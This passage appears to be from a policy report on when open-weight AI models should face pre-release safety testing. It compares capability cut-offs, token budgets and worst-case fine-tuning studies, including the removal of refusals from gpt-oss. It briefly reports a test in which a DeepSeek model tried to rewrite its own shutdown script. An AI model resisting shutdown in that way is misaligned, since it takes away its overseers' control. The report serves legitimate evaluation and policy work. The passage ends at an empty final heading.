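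All the lags in months also leave out any time a closed model spent in private use before it became known or available. Epoch can include only models with enough public benchmark results, so it misses some of the strongest closed ones. These omissions matter less for a rule that compares open models with products already on sale than for one meant to protect against abilities that are new to the world.

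Safeguards can also lower a closed model's score by making it refuse some questions. CAISI ran its capability tests on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off. The Artificial Analysis results in Mozilla's report are for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, so these models could look weaker than they are if some questions went to a less capable fallback.

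### What makes it look too large

AISI didn't look for the prompts and tools that would get the best results from each open model, and it thinks its scores slightly understate what the models can do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on maths problems without a prompt from its developer, Z.ai, telling it how to format its answers. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check that it had set the model up properly.

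A test that gives every model the same number of tokens doesn't account for price. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. Open models can use more tokens for the same money. A full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

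More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one run out of ten. If its true success rate is 10 percent and the runs are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.9^10). AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, but a real company might notice the failed attempts. An attacker avoids that risk on tasks that can be practised in private, such as building an exploit for downloaded software.

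### Is the lag shrinking?

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the best closed models on general capability, with no clear trend. Epoch's earlier study found an average lag of three months and about 7 ECI points from January 2023 to October 2025. The later figures of four months and 8 points are slightly larger, but too uncertain to show that open models were falling further behind. The gap on 1 September was smaller, at five points, but that figure covers a single day. Raschka's figures for the lag at release also show no steady trend.

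Mozilla's fit to the METR data suggests that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This extrapolation is fragile because time horizons are very uncertain for the strongest models and open developers gain much of their speed by following closed ones.

The evidence for a shrinking lag is stronger in hacking, at least up to mid-2026. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, compared with four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months is based on different benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

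AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A lag measured back from an open model's release covers only the levels that open models have already reached, so it can't measure this. In June, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on separate cyber tasks, while Mythos Preview, then two months old, was far ahead of it. If no open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on hacking by 7 December, the lag at that level will be at least eight months, however short it was at lower levels.

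## Choosing the cut-off: missed releases against needless tests

Most open-weight models score several points below the best closed model at release, so a cut-off at the level of the best model would miss nearly all of them. A lower cut-off catches more of them but also covers models that pose no unusual danger. The right cut-off depends on how far open models trail, how often the rule changes, and how much worse a missed release is than a needless test.

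### Fixed, relative and revised cut-offs

A fixed cut-off is a number, such as 150 on the ECI, that stays in force until someone amends the rule. Developers can plan around it, and a competitor's release doesn't change it. A relative cut-off is set a certain distance below the best available model's score, such as eight points, so it rises whenever a better model comes out. A revised cut-off is a number that an agency resets on a schedule, perhaps every January and July.

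A relative cut-off can also measure the distance in time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

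The difference in wording could matter because the Forum compares new models only with widely deployed ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations, would therefore not raise the threshold. It could under Brundage and colleagues' definition, because the state of the art may include models that the public can't use. Both groups wrote their definitions for purposes other than triggering pre-release testing. The Forum uses its definition to decide which companies can join, and made it deliberately broad. Brundage and colleagues wanted to identify companies that should undergo audits.

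The 12-month definition gives developers unusually long notice of changes to the cut-off because the models that determine it are already out. Based on Epoch AI's September scores, the cut-off on 5 December 2026 is 153.1, the score of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. It rises to 155.1 on 11 December, a year after the release of GPT-5.2 Pro, and to 161.7 on 23 April 2027, a year after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro. If the cut-off is instead defined as a distance in points from the leading model, a rival's launch can immediately move a model out of the rule's scope.

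### How far below the best model to go

Suppose the best model's score rises by s points a year, and the best open-weight model scores what the best closed model scored L months earlier. Over those L months the closed frontier has risen by L/12 of a year's progress, so:

gap = s × L/12

To catch even the strongest open-weight model, a relative cut-off must be at least as far below the best model's score as that open-weight model is. If the best score rises 15 points a year and open-weight models lag by four months, that gap is 5 points. This is about the width of the uncertainty around a single score. For example, Epoch's September estimate for Kimi K3 is 157.3, with a 90 percent interval from 154.7 to 159.7.

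At the current pace of 14 points a year, a six-month lag equals a gap of 7 points, close to the average of 8 that Epoch AI measured in early 2026. The looser four-month estimate gives 4.7 points, which is too small because it counts statistical ties as catching up, while a legal cut-off compares the scores themselves.

Even 8 points is only an average, so a rule that reaches only that far will miss open models whenever the gap is wider. The formula assumes steady progress, but scores rise in jumps. DeepSeek published V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and was 12.5 points behind the best closed model. If V4 Pro had come out two days earlier, it would have been 9.3 points behind.

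### Three cut-offs applied to real releases

The table applies three cut-offs to the twelve open-weight releases from the earlier table that have scores in Epoch's September edition. Some scores and gaps differ slightly because the earlier table used the May edition. Epoch also scored other open-weight models from the same period, such as gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7. In the last column, a regulator resets the cut-off every 1 January and 1 July to eight points below the best model at the time. This gives a cut-off of 134.7 for the first half of 2025, then 139.5, 147.1 and 154.5 for the next three half-years.

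| Open release | ECI score | Points below the best model | Fixed at 150 | Within 8 points | Reset every half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 142.0 | 5.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | 140.6 | 6.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 2.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 140.7 | 6.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 4.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
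| DeepSeek V3.2 | 146.5 | 6.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 6.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5 | 146.2 | 10.0 | No | No | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 7.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 12.5 | No | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total caught | | | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

A cut-off distance of 5 points, which the round figures suggested, would have caught only Qwen3-235B Thinking and Kimi K2 Thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 would have missed it by under 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in their scores. The 12-month definition catches all twelve.

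The fixed cut-off of 150 is GPT-5's score. A regulator who adopted it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 would have waited more than eight months for it to catch one of these releases, Kimi K2.6. Four others came out in the meantime, three of which each had the highest score of any open-weight model when it was released. That wait is longer than the average lag, so a regulator who sets a fixed cut-off at today's frontier can't count on it catching a release within four months.

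If a frontier open release must have the highest ECI score of any open-weight model on its publication day, eight of the twelve releases qualify. The fixed cut-off catches three of the eight. The eight-point distance catches seven, but it also flags Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b, which are false positives. It misses GLM-5.2, which, according to CAISI, probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release.

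That miss points to a flaw in measuring distance from closed models. GLM-5.2 fell outside the eight-point cut-off because closed models had pulled further ahead, but people could do just as much with its weights. Safeguards and account checks limit how people can use a closed model, so an open model well behind it may still be the first to make some abilities available to everyone. One remedy is a second trigger for any model that beats every open-weight model already published. This would have caught GLM-5.2, and also DeepSeek V3.2, which beat Kimi K2 Thinking by only 0.4 points.

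The half-yearly cut-off caught more releases than the eight-point distance because it stayed fixed while the best model's score rose. By the time GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, the January cut-off was 15 points below the best model. Leaving the cut-off unchanged for six months also leads to more needless tests towards the end of each period, and gives developers a reason to delay releases until the next update. GLM-5.2 was above the cut-off on 16 June but would have been below it on 1 July, so Z.ai could have avoided the rule by holding the weights for 15 days.

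More frequent resets would reduce that incentive, but someone needs the authority to make them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that passing legislation is generally harder and takes more resources than agency rulemaking, so a legislature could put the method and dates in the statute and leave the number to an agency. The agency would also have to respond when the index changes. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the ECI moved to a different statistical model on 4 November 2026, so a number chosen in September might not represent the same level of ability in December.

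### How many models each cut-off covers

A fixed cut-off at today's frontier at first covers only closed models. After roughly the lag between closed and open-weight models, the best open-weight model reaches it, followed by its close rivals and eventually by models small enough to run on a good home computer. For example, a cut-off of 130, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the index in June 2024, would have missed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (129.0) the following month but covered DeepSeek-V3 that December. By August 2025 it would also have covered gpt-oss-20b (136.8), the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models.

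Epoch's September scores show how quickly the testing workload grows under a fixed cut-off. Counting open and closed models together, six released in 2025 scored at least 150, compared with 35 released between January and mid-August 2026, about a ninefold increase in the annual rate. The eight-point distance covers 46 models from 2025 and 28 from the same part of 2026, which is almost the same annual rate, so a regulator with a fixed staff could plan for it.

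The 12-month definition is much broader, covering 52 of the 58 models that Epoch scored from January to mid-August 2026. Epoch concentrates on models that might be near the frontier, so the share among all models on Hugging Face would be far smaller. Still, a rule based on this definition would have required tests of several small, cheap models as well as the leading ones. It would have included gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, even though that model was more than 10 points behind the frontier, because the best year-old model scored only 130.

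A change in the pace of progress has opposite effects on a cut-off set in months and one set in points. If the frontier rose by only 2 points a year, a 12-month cut-off would cover only models within about 2 points of the best. Few models would qualify, an effect Brundage and colleagues warn about. An eight-point cut-off would then span four years of progress and cover a growing number of models. If the frontier instead rose by 30 points a year, the 12-month cut-off would include models up to 30 points below the best, but the eight-point cut-off would span only about three months of progress and miss open models that lag by four months.

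In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast similar patterns for training compute. They projected the total computing power available for AI, assumed what share would go to training, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 operations rises from 45 at the end of 2025 to 77 a year later and 165 by the end of 2028. Above 10^26, it rises from 7 to 24 and then 81 over the same period. For a relative threshold at one-tenth of the largest training run so far, the median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, with 90 percent ranges from 6 to 35.

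By mid-April 2025 Epoch had counted 30 models above 10^25 operations, six of them released in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, within the forecast range of 32 to 64. The forecasting method also reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, but this is weak support because it was built partly on data from those years.

Later years are harder to check because developers disclose little. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and it inferred the compute of some other models, such as Claude 3 Opus, from their benchmark scores. The forecasts may be too high if companies put more of their computing power into running models. Kumar and Manning assumed that training's share would fall only from 40 percent in 2026 to 30 percent in 2027, but Brundage and colleagues note that the computing power used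 to run models has become relatively more important.

Although a relative compute threshold catches a steady number of models, it can miss open-weight ones. If Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is right, that model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, about 50 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. A threshold at one-tenth of Grok 4's compute would exclude V4 Pro and every other open release in the table for which Epoch has an estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a compute threshold can also leave evaluators with too many large models that have only harmless abilities.

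### What a missed release is worth

In an invented example, developers publish 200 open-weight models in a year, 8 of which are frontier releases. A low cut-off catches all 8 but also requires testing 40 other models. With a high cut-off, only 6 other models are tested, but 2 of the 8 frontier releases are missed.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier releases caught | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
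| Coverage | 100% | 75% |
| Other models caught | 40 of 192 | 6 of 192 |
| False positive rate | 21% | 3% |
| Share of caught models that are frontier releases | 17% | 50% |

The false positive rate understates the burden that the low cut-off puts on the people applying it. The cut-off flags only about a fifth of the harmless models, yet five out of six tests are needless because harmless models outnumber frontier releases by 24 to 1.

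Moving from the high cut-off to the low one adds 34 needless tests and prevents 2 misses, or 17 needless tests per miss. The low cut-off is therefore worth it if a miss costs more than 17 times as much as a needless test. (Counting the cost of testing the two extra frontier releases as well would raise the figure to 18.)

The cost of a miss here is an average over all missed releases, most of which would not cause serious harm. If a needless test costs $200,000, including the delay, the low cut-off is worthwhile when the average miss costs more than $3.4 million. If a test would have prevented serious harm in only one missed release out of 50, that harm would have to exceed $170 million. Someone worried about an engineered pandemic would find the low cut-off an easy choice, but someone who expects a typical open-weight release to add little to what criminals can already do might not.

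The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may err towards assessing extra models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. But a developer that does this knows its own models and pays for its own tests. A regulator that did the same would make companies pay for extra tests they had no say in.

Staffing limits testing as well as money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to AI safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people who work specifically on frontier AI. If a full test occupies one team for two weeks, the low cut-off needs 96 team-weeks a year and the high one needs 24. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a rule that creates more demand for audits than auditors can meet encourages hurried, low-quality work. A low cut-off could therefore cover every release that needs testing but make the tests worse at finding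 danger.

### Who bears the needless tests

A large company can absorb an unnecessary test more easily than a start-up can. Brundage and colleagues say that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might not launch their products at all. A small developer may not know whether the rule applies to its model, because *Epoch AI* requires results on at least four benchmarks for an ECI score and nobody may have run them. Someone has to pay for those runs before anyone can tell whether a full test is required.

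Revenue floors would exempt many of these companies. A less drastic approach is to cover them all but vary how rigorous the tests are. In a post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had advocated more rigorous tests for frontier models than for models behind them, which would favour challengers. He also supported testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier, but didn't specify how close.

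#### A light test first

A quick test can clear most of the harmless models before anyone starts a longer one. In what the Forum calls a relative capability assessment, evaluators compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, for example, they may need no further biology tests. These assessments are mostly automated and take days. Tests for the specific skills a novice would need to build a weapon can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

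The Forum allows two kinds of comparison. A model can pass if it is less capable than a model judged safe without any safeguards. It can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that safeguards have made safe, provided it will have the same safeguards. Only the first comparison works for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. Open-weight models may therefore have fewer suitable comparison models as the leading models come to depend more on safeguards.

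In the invented example, suppose a light test costs a tenth as much as a full one, sends all 8 frontier releases on to full testing and clears 30 of the 40 other models. The waste on those 40 falls to the equivalent of 14 full tests (4 for the light tests and 10 for the models that the light test fails to clear). That is 8 more than under the high cut-off, so the low cut-off is now worthwhile if a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a needless full test. If the light test wrongly cleared one of the frontier releases, a miss would have to be more than 8 times as bad.

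#### One test per family

Many open-weight models are variants of other models. A compressed copy, for example, stores the weights less precisely so that they fit on cheaper hardware. It usually does slightly worse than the original, so testing it as well would rarely reveal anything new. If 20 of the 40 extra models in the example were compressed copies of the frontier releases, testing one model per family would halve the needless tests, and the break-even figure would fall from 17 to 7 even without a light test.

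The regulator has to choose which member of a model family to test, and the largest isn't always the strongest. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on the same day in July 2026. In Epoch's September scores, Inkling-Small got 150.2 and the larger Inkling got 148.7, although their intervals overlap. A cut-off of 150 would have covered only the smaller model. It would be safer to run the light test on every member and the full test on whichever does best.

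A family clearance also needs an expiry condition. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 154.4 in its July version, five points more than the April version of V4 Pro, the heavier model in the series. A test of V4 Pro in April would have provided little information about V4 Flash in July. Fine-tuned versions raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The original's test is enough for most of them, but not for Heron, the hypothetical model trained on virology papers. Kumar and Manning point out that a rule covering companies that modify models could apply to many more models than they forecast, because their figures exclude these adaptations.

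A family rule works less well for distilled models. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers may reach the cut-off by scoring well on familiar benchmarks without being as good at unfamiliar problems. If the stronger model belongs to another company, there may be no earlier test to rely on, or the developer may not want to admit where the answers came from. A light test on private questions would be a fairer way to clear these models.

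Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators quickly grant exemptions in cases that none of these rules anticipate. This helps a developer only if the answer arrives within days. Such exemptions also restore some of the discretion that a numeric cut-off was supposed to remove.

### Separate cut-offs for separate dangers

A general cut-off can miss a dangerous specialised model, such as one for virology, and catch one that is very good at mathematics but not considered dangerous. According to the Forum, some developers exempt models below a compute threshold, with exceptions for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

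Scores for separate skills can rank even the leading general models differently from a general index. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In software engineering the order was reversed, with 167 for Fable and 164 for Astra. A regulator concerned with software skills would want the second ranking. Epoch's cyber index can score a model even if it has too few results for a general score, so a missing maths result wouldn't exempt a model specialised in hacking from testing.

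A relative cut-off would need a different distance for each danger. AISI's range for the lag in hacking goes up to seven months. If cyber scores rose by 14 points a year, a seven-month lag would require a distance of 8.2 points, while a four-month lag would require 4.7. Even 8.2 points could have been too small after closed models' cyber ability jumped in April 2026.

A fixed cut-off makes more sense for a specific danger than for general ability. The release of a better model doesn't increase the amount of help a novice needs to grow a pathogen, so it shouldn't automatically raise the level at which testing becomes worthwhile. A regulator might still raise that level if defences improved, or if published models already gave the same help and another would add little.

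Brundage and colleagues suggest combining a general threshold with others for specific risks, so that a model is covered if it crosses any one of them. This reduces misses but adds false positives. If three tests each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless models and their errors are independent, together they flag 14 percent (1 − 0.95^3), or about 27 of the 192 harmless models in the example. The errors would probably overlap, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. If they overlapped completely, the combined rate would stay at 5 percent, or about 10 models.

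## Measuring the score before the weights are published

A cut-off is useful only if someone measures the model's score before the developer publishes the weights. That score depends on how the tester runs the model, and people who download it may later find ways to make it more capable than it was in the test. A measurement good enough for a closed model can therefore be too low for an open-weight one.

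### From training to publication

Developers usually run most of the tests themselves, close to the end of training. They can benchmark unfinished versions earlier, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that the results might not be informative before fine-tuning. Any outside testers get a nearly finished version before the decision on whether to publish.

Thinking Machines followed this order with Inkling in July 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company tested what the model knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could use that knowledge. It also gave four outside organisations early access, including FAR.AI, which tested for weapons and cyber dangers, and Apollo Research, which tested for scheming and sabotage. The company then made the release decision itself, concluding that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight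 models.

DeepSeek published a more formal procedure on 3 December. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will require separate approvals for offering a model on its own service and for releasing it openly. It will compare each model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. A model that matches the best open-weight model in any area needs extra analysis and the approval of an ethics committee. GLM-5.2, which the eight-point cut-off missed, would probably have met that condition for cyberattacks. If a model also matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek must document a safety margin before publishing the weights.

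DeepSeek's AI risk management policy contains no fixed numbers, and the company still makes the judgment itself. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts joining when necessary.

Government testers depend on the access the developer gives them. They could test Kimi K3 only through Moonshot's hosting, whereas CAISI could run GLM-5.2 itself because Z.ai had already published the weights. A pre-release rule for open-weight models would need to give testers the weights, or equivalent access on the developer's machines, because testers who can only send requests to a service usually can't retrain the model. The rule would also need to allow enough time for testing. The American framework allows up to 30 days and Warner's bill 21, but neither period restarts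 if the developer changes the model partway through.

Such changes can matter a lot. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI received two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and that the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A regulator who had tested only the earlier version would have recorded too low a score.

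Open weights make it easy to check that the developer published the version the testers examined. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to use cryptographic signatures to confirm that a downloaded model matches the original. A regulator could similarly record a digital fingerprint of the tested file, and anyone could compare it with the published file's. A mismatch would show that the test results might not apply to the published model, but not that this model was more dangerous.

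### Testing to find out whether to test

A capability threshold is circular in practice because the duty to test depends on a score that nobody knows until someone has done some testing. The usual solution is to start with cheap tests and set their cut-off below the actual threshold.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, shows how this could work. The developer runs inexpensive benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. It then runs full evaluations if the model reaches any preset score, or if the developer has specifically trained it on chemical or biological data. That last condition would catch a specialised model with mediocre general scores.

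METR left the threshold scores in its template blank but said to set them well below the scores of human experts and reference models. On BioLP-Bench, a test of understanding laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4 percent and GPT-4o scored 20 percent, so a developer might set the threshold at 15 percent. The template's reference scores come from 2024, and a regulator would need harder tests by now.

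The cheap tests can start before training ends, which gives evaluators notice. Suppose the main cut-off is 150 and the preliminary one is 144. Six weeks before the end of training, a model scores 141 and is gaining about a point a week. The developer can forecast a final score of 147 and book a full test immediately, although the model has reached neither cut-off. The forecast could easily be wrong by a few points, which is one reason for the gap between the two cut-offs.

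METR's template also calls for a new full evaluation when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as additional operations. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year and training runs don't grow, effective compute quadruples in about nine months, so the six-month limit would apply first.

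Security is another reason to test early. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, recommends testing a model before employees use it widely, because someone could misuse it internally or steal it. If a thief published the weights, a later pre-release test would be pointless.

### How much computing the test allows

A model working on a long task uses tokens to plan, run commands and correct its mistakes. Testers normally limit how many it can use, and a model that reaches the limit fails even if it was making progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, the network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until its budget was at least 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, all the models would have looked incapable of it.

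The underlying study measured how scores changed as the token budget rose. AISI ran ten models on 71 separate hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five models on the network attack with up to 100 million. Each model made five attempts at each task and learned whether it had succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on software, mathematics, medical and general knowledge benchmarks. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of memory, and could submit more than one answer.

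Models needed budgets of 10 million tokens or more to solve about 8 percent of the separate hacking tasks. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI also estimated time horizons for hacking, using an 80 percent success rate instead of METR's 50 percent. For the strongest models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A rule with an 8-hour cut-off would therefore cover these models if they were tested with 50 million tokens, but not if they were tested with 2.5 million.

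Larger budgets didn't help everywhere:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

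The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. A fair test should give a model only the feedback a real user would have. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can see whether the attack works, but someone asking for biological advice may not find out for weeks whether the advice was right.

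The study tested only Anthropic and OpenAI models, so it doesn't directly show how much open-weight models gain from a larger token budget. But newer models generally gained more than older ones, and AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the separate tasks when it compared GLM-5.2 with closed models. GLM-5.2 could probably have solved more of those tasks with a larger budget.

A rule could require testers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

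growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as weak. If a model solves 40 percent of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43 percent with 50 million, growth is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. Because the score is still rising this quickly, a test that ends at 50 million tokens has stopped too soon, and its score is only a lower bound.

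Running such tests is fairly cheap. AISI's network attack cost about $46 per full run with GLM-5.2. At that price per token, five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most about $8,000. Researchers outside government already use budgets of this size. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave each of four AI agents 100 million tokens per task. A harder problem is that some models may keep improving with more tokens, beyond any budget a tester can afford. AISI cites a software test on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens.

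### Measuring what the model could become

People who download an open-weight model can keep improving it for years with further training, new tools and larger token budgets. A pre-release test should therefore estimate the best score the model could reach after modification. Warner's phrase "could be modified to exhibit" expresses the same idea in law.

Few developers publish such an estimate. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found no standard procedure for testing models under modification. Testers can't try every possible change, and researchers don't yet know which ones a worst-case test needs to include. Casper and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model that had learned little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answer. Removing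 hacking material from training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, may therefore make less difference once users add documents and tools.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public attempt at a worst-case test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but not build an equivalent from scratch. They made copies that no longer refused harmful requests, then trained some further on biology with web browsing and others on hacking challenges. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed o3 and several open-weight models.

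In biology, the modified model did much better than the published one, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the published version scored zero because it declined to answer, while the modified version beat the human expert baseline. Anyone applying a numeric threshold to an open-weight model shouldn't count a refusal as inability. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three.

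Further training barely improved the model's hacking ability. The modified model failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints, and none of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or handling tools badly, which training on hacking challenges did little to fix.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model didn't reach the company's "High" level in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

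The study probably didn't find the model's true maximum. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and that more pretraining might have added knowledge. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so those models' worst-case abilities were higher than the comparison suggests. This somewhat strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to existing danger. But the small gain in hacking may not hold for the much stronger agents of late 2026, which are less likely to fail because they give up or mishandle a tool.

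Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published tests of this kind. Thinking Machines Lab did a worst-case fine-tuning study of Inkling, though it says Inkling is not among the most capable models. DeepSeek's new policy requires tests without the filters used in its online service. Filters can change the results. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without filters and 12 percent with them. But tests without filters show only how the published model behaves, not what it could do after more training.

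### What a second tester can establish

A reported score can be lower than a model's true ability, by accident or by design. If a second team tests the same weights with the same settings and gets a similar result, the first team probably reported its result honestly and wasn't unusually unlucky. But if both teams allowed too few tokens, both scores will be too low. The second team learns more by choosing its own prompts, tools and token limit.

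A success is stronger evidence than a failure because it proves that the model can do the task. That is a reason to use the highest score any competent team obtains, but the highest score tends to be too high because some of the differences between teams are random. The 90 percent interval around Kimi K3's ECI score extends about 2.5 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5 points. If five teams measured the same model with independent errors of that size, the highest of their scores would on average be 1.7 points too high. A regulator could avoid this bias by having the team with the best method repeat its test and averaging its results.

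Independent testers also need money that doesn't depend on the result. RAND's *Canary*, a joint project with METR to develop pre-release evaluations, relies mainly on philanthropy. Once the weights are public, anyone can repeat the tests and could expose a false score. That risk may deter developers from cheating, but a false score discovered at that stage would be found too late to undo the release.

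### A margin below the level of concern

The cut-off has to leave room for later improvement and for measurement error. Suppose that a model becomes worrying at a score of T, and that users can add m points after release. A model whose true score at release is T − m can then reach T. If the test can give a result up to e points too low, that model might score only T − m − e. So:

test cut-off = T − m − e

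Suppose T is 160 on the ECI and e is 2.5. The table shows the cut-off for four values of m, and how many of the twelve open-weight releases in the previous section each would have covered.

| Later improvement (m) | Test cut-off | Releases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 157.5 | 0 of 12 |
| 4 | 153.5 | 1 of 12 |
| 10 | 147.5 | 5 of 12 |
| 15 | 142.5 | 9 of 12 |

The choice of m therefore matters far more than the measurement error, and m is the number we know least about. OpenAI's hacking experiments suggest that it can be close to zero for a model already extensively trained to use tools. But GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet 15.5 points apart on Anthropic's index. That gap reflects a leading company's work rather than an ordinary downloader's, and it is on a different version of the scale, so it is at best a rough guide to how large m could be.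 Casper and colleagues say that a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning can significantly improve on a model's advertised abilities, but that researchers don't understand these gains well for open-weight models.

The value of m also depends on how far ahead the regulator looks. Someone choosing it in early 2024 might have allowed for better prompts and tools but would have struggled to predict how much reasoning training would add. Tokens are also getting cheaper, so a quantity that only a government can afford today may be within a criminal's budget in two years.

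Better testing reduces the margin, m. If evaluators have already fine-tuned the model and used a large token budget, their score includes some of the later improvement, so m needs to cover only what users could add beyond that. Suppose users could eventually add 10 points and the evaluators' modifications add 6. Then m falls to 4, and a cut-off of 153.5 for the modified model is equivalent to 147.5 for the original. A regulator could use the lower cut-off for a simpler first test of the original model and the higher one for the full test of the modified model.

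A margin on a general index would not reliably have caught Heron, because its general score didn't change when virology training made it dangerous. Each danger's separate cut-off therefore needs its own margin.

### The cost of waiting

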